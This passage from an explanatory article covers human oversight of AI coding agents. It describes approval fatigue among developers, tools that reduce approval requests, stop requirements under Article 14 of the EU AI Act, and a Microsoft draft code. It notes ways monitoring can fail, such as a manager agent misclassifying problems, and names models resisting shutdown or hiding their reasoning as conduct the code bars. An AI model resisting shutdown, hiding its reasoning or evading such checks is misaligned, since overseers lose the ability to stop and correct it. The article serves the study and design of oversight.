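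*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to report approving code they did not fully understand. Of the responses about what would make developers give agents more freedom, 59 per cent mentioned limits on the agent, a clear view of its actions or a way to reverse them. One developer wanted to decide what an agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action".

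Several tools try to reduce the number of requests:

- **Automatic review:** Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses a classifier to judge actions that its fixed rules do not cover. It blocks about 4 per cent of these and first tells the agent why, so that the agent can try a safer method. Only about 7 per cent of chats lead to an interruption of the user.
- **Learning from the user:** *Hedwig* (2026) describes an agent that uses a developer's past approvals, refusals and corrections to decide when to ask. It is a prototype, and its designers had not yet tested it in a user study.
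- **A manager agent:** Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes an agent that delegates work to others, checks their results and passes on only the decisions that a person has to make. Some users of such arrangements may already run hundreds or thousands of agents.

Each of these tools takes over part of the job of noticing trouble. If Hedwig learns from someone who approves nearly everything without reading it, it may learn to ask only rarely. If a manager agent misclassifies a problem as routine, the user won't see it unless the interface also shows the agents' actions directly. People who supervise through a manager agent therefore need a stop control that reaches all the agents without going through the manager.

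None of these studies measured how quickly a person could find and stop one harmful agent out of a hundred. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they can oversee their agents and intervene. These figures would be most useful if they included the time from a harmful action to a complete stop.

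### Article 14 and Microsoft's draft code

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The design of such a system must allow overseers to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

This wording covers more than a button that ends a process, because a half-finished task may not be a safe state. But the article sets no time limit for the stop and requires such measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. It also leaves out many agents. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk under the Act, while an agent that tidies someone's inbox probably is not.

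The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

Microsoft has approached the problem by drafting rules for how the models it develops itself behave. On 14 September 2026, it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) linked the draft to growing concern in the industry about controlling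 future AI.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's 37-page code is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, so nobody can judge its effect yet. The rule on failing a task could make some overrides unnecessary, since under it an agent that has lost track of its permissions should do nothing. The rule on shutdown is less useful without a control outside the model, because even a perfectly obedient agent has to receive the order to stop. Yue's messages may not have reached the model until it was too late.
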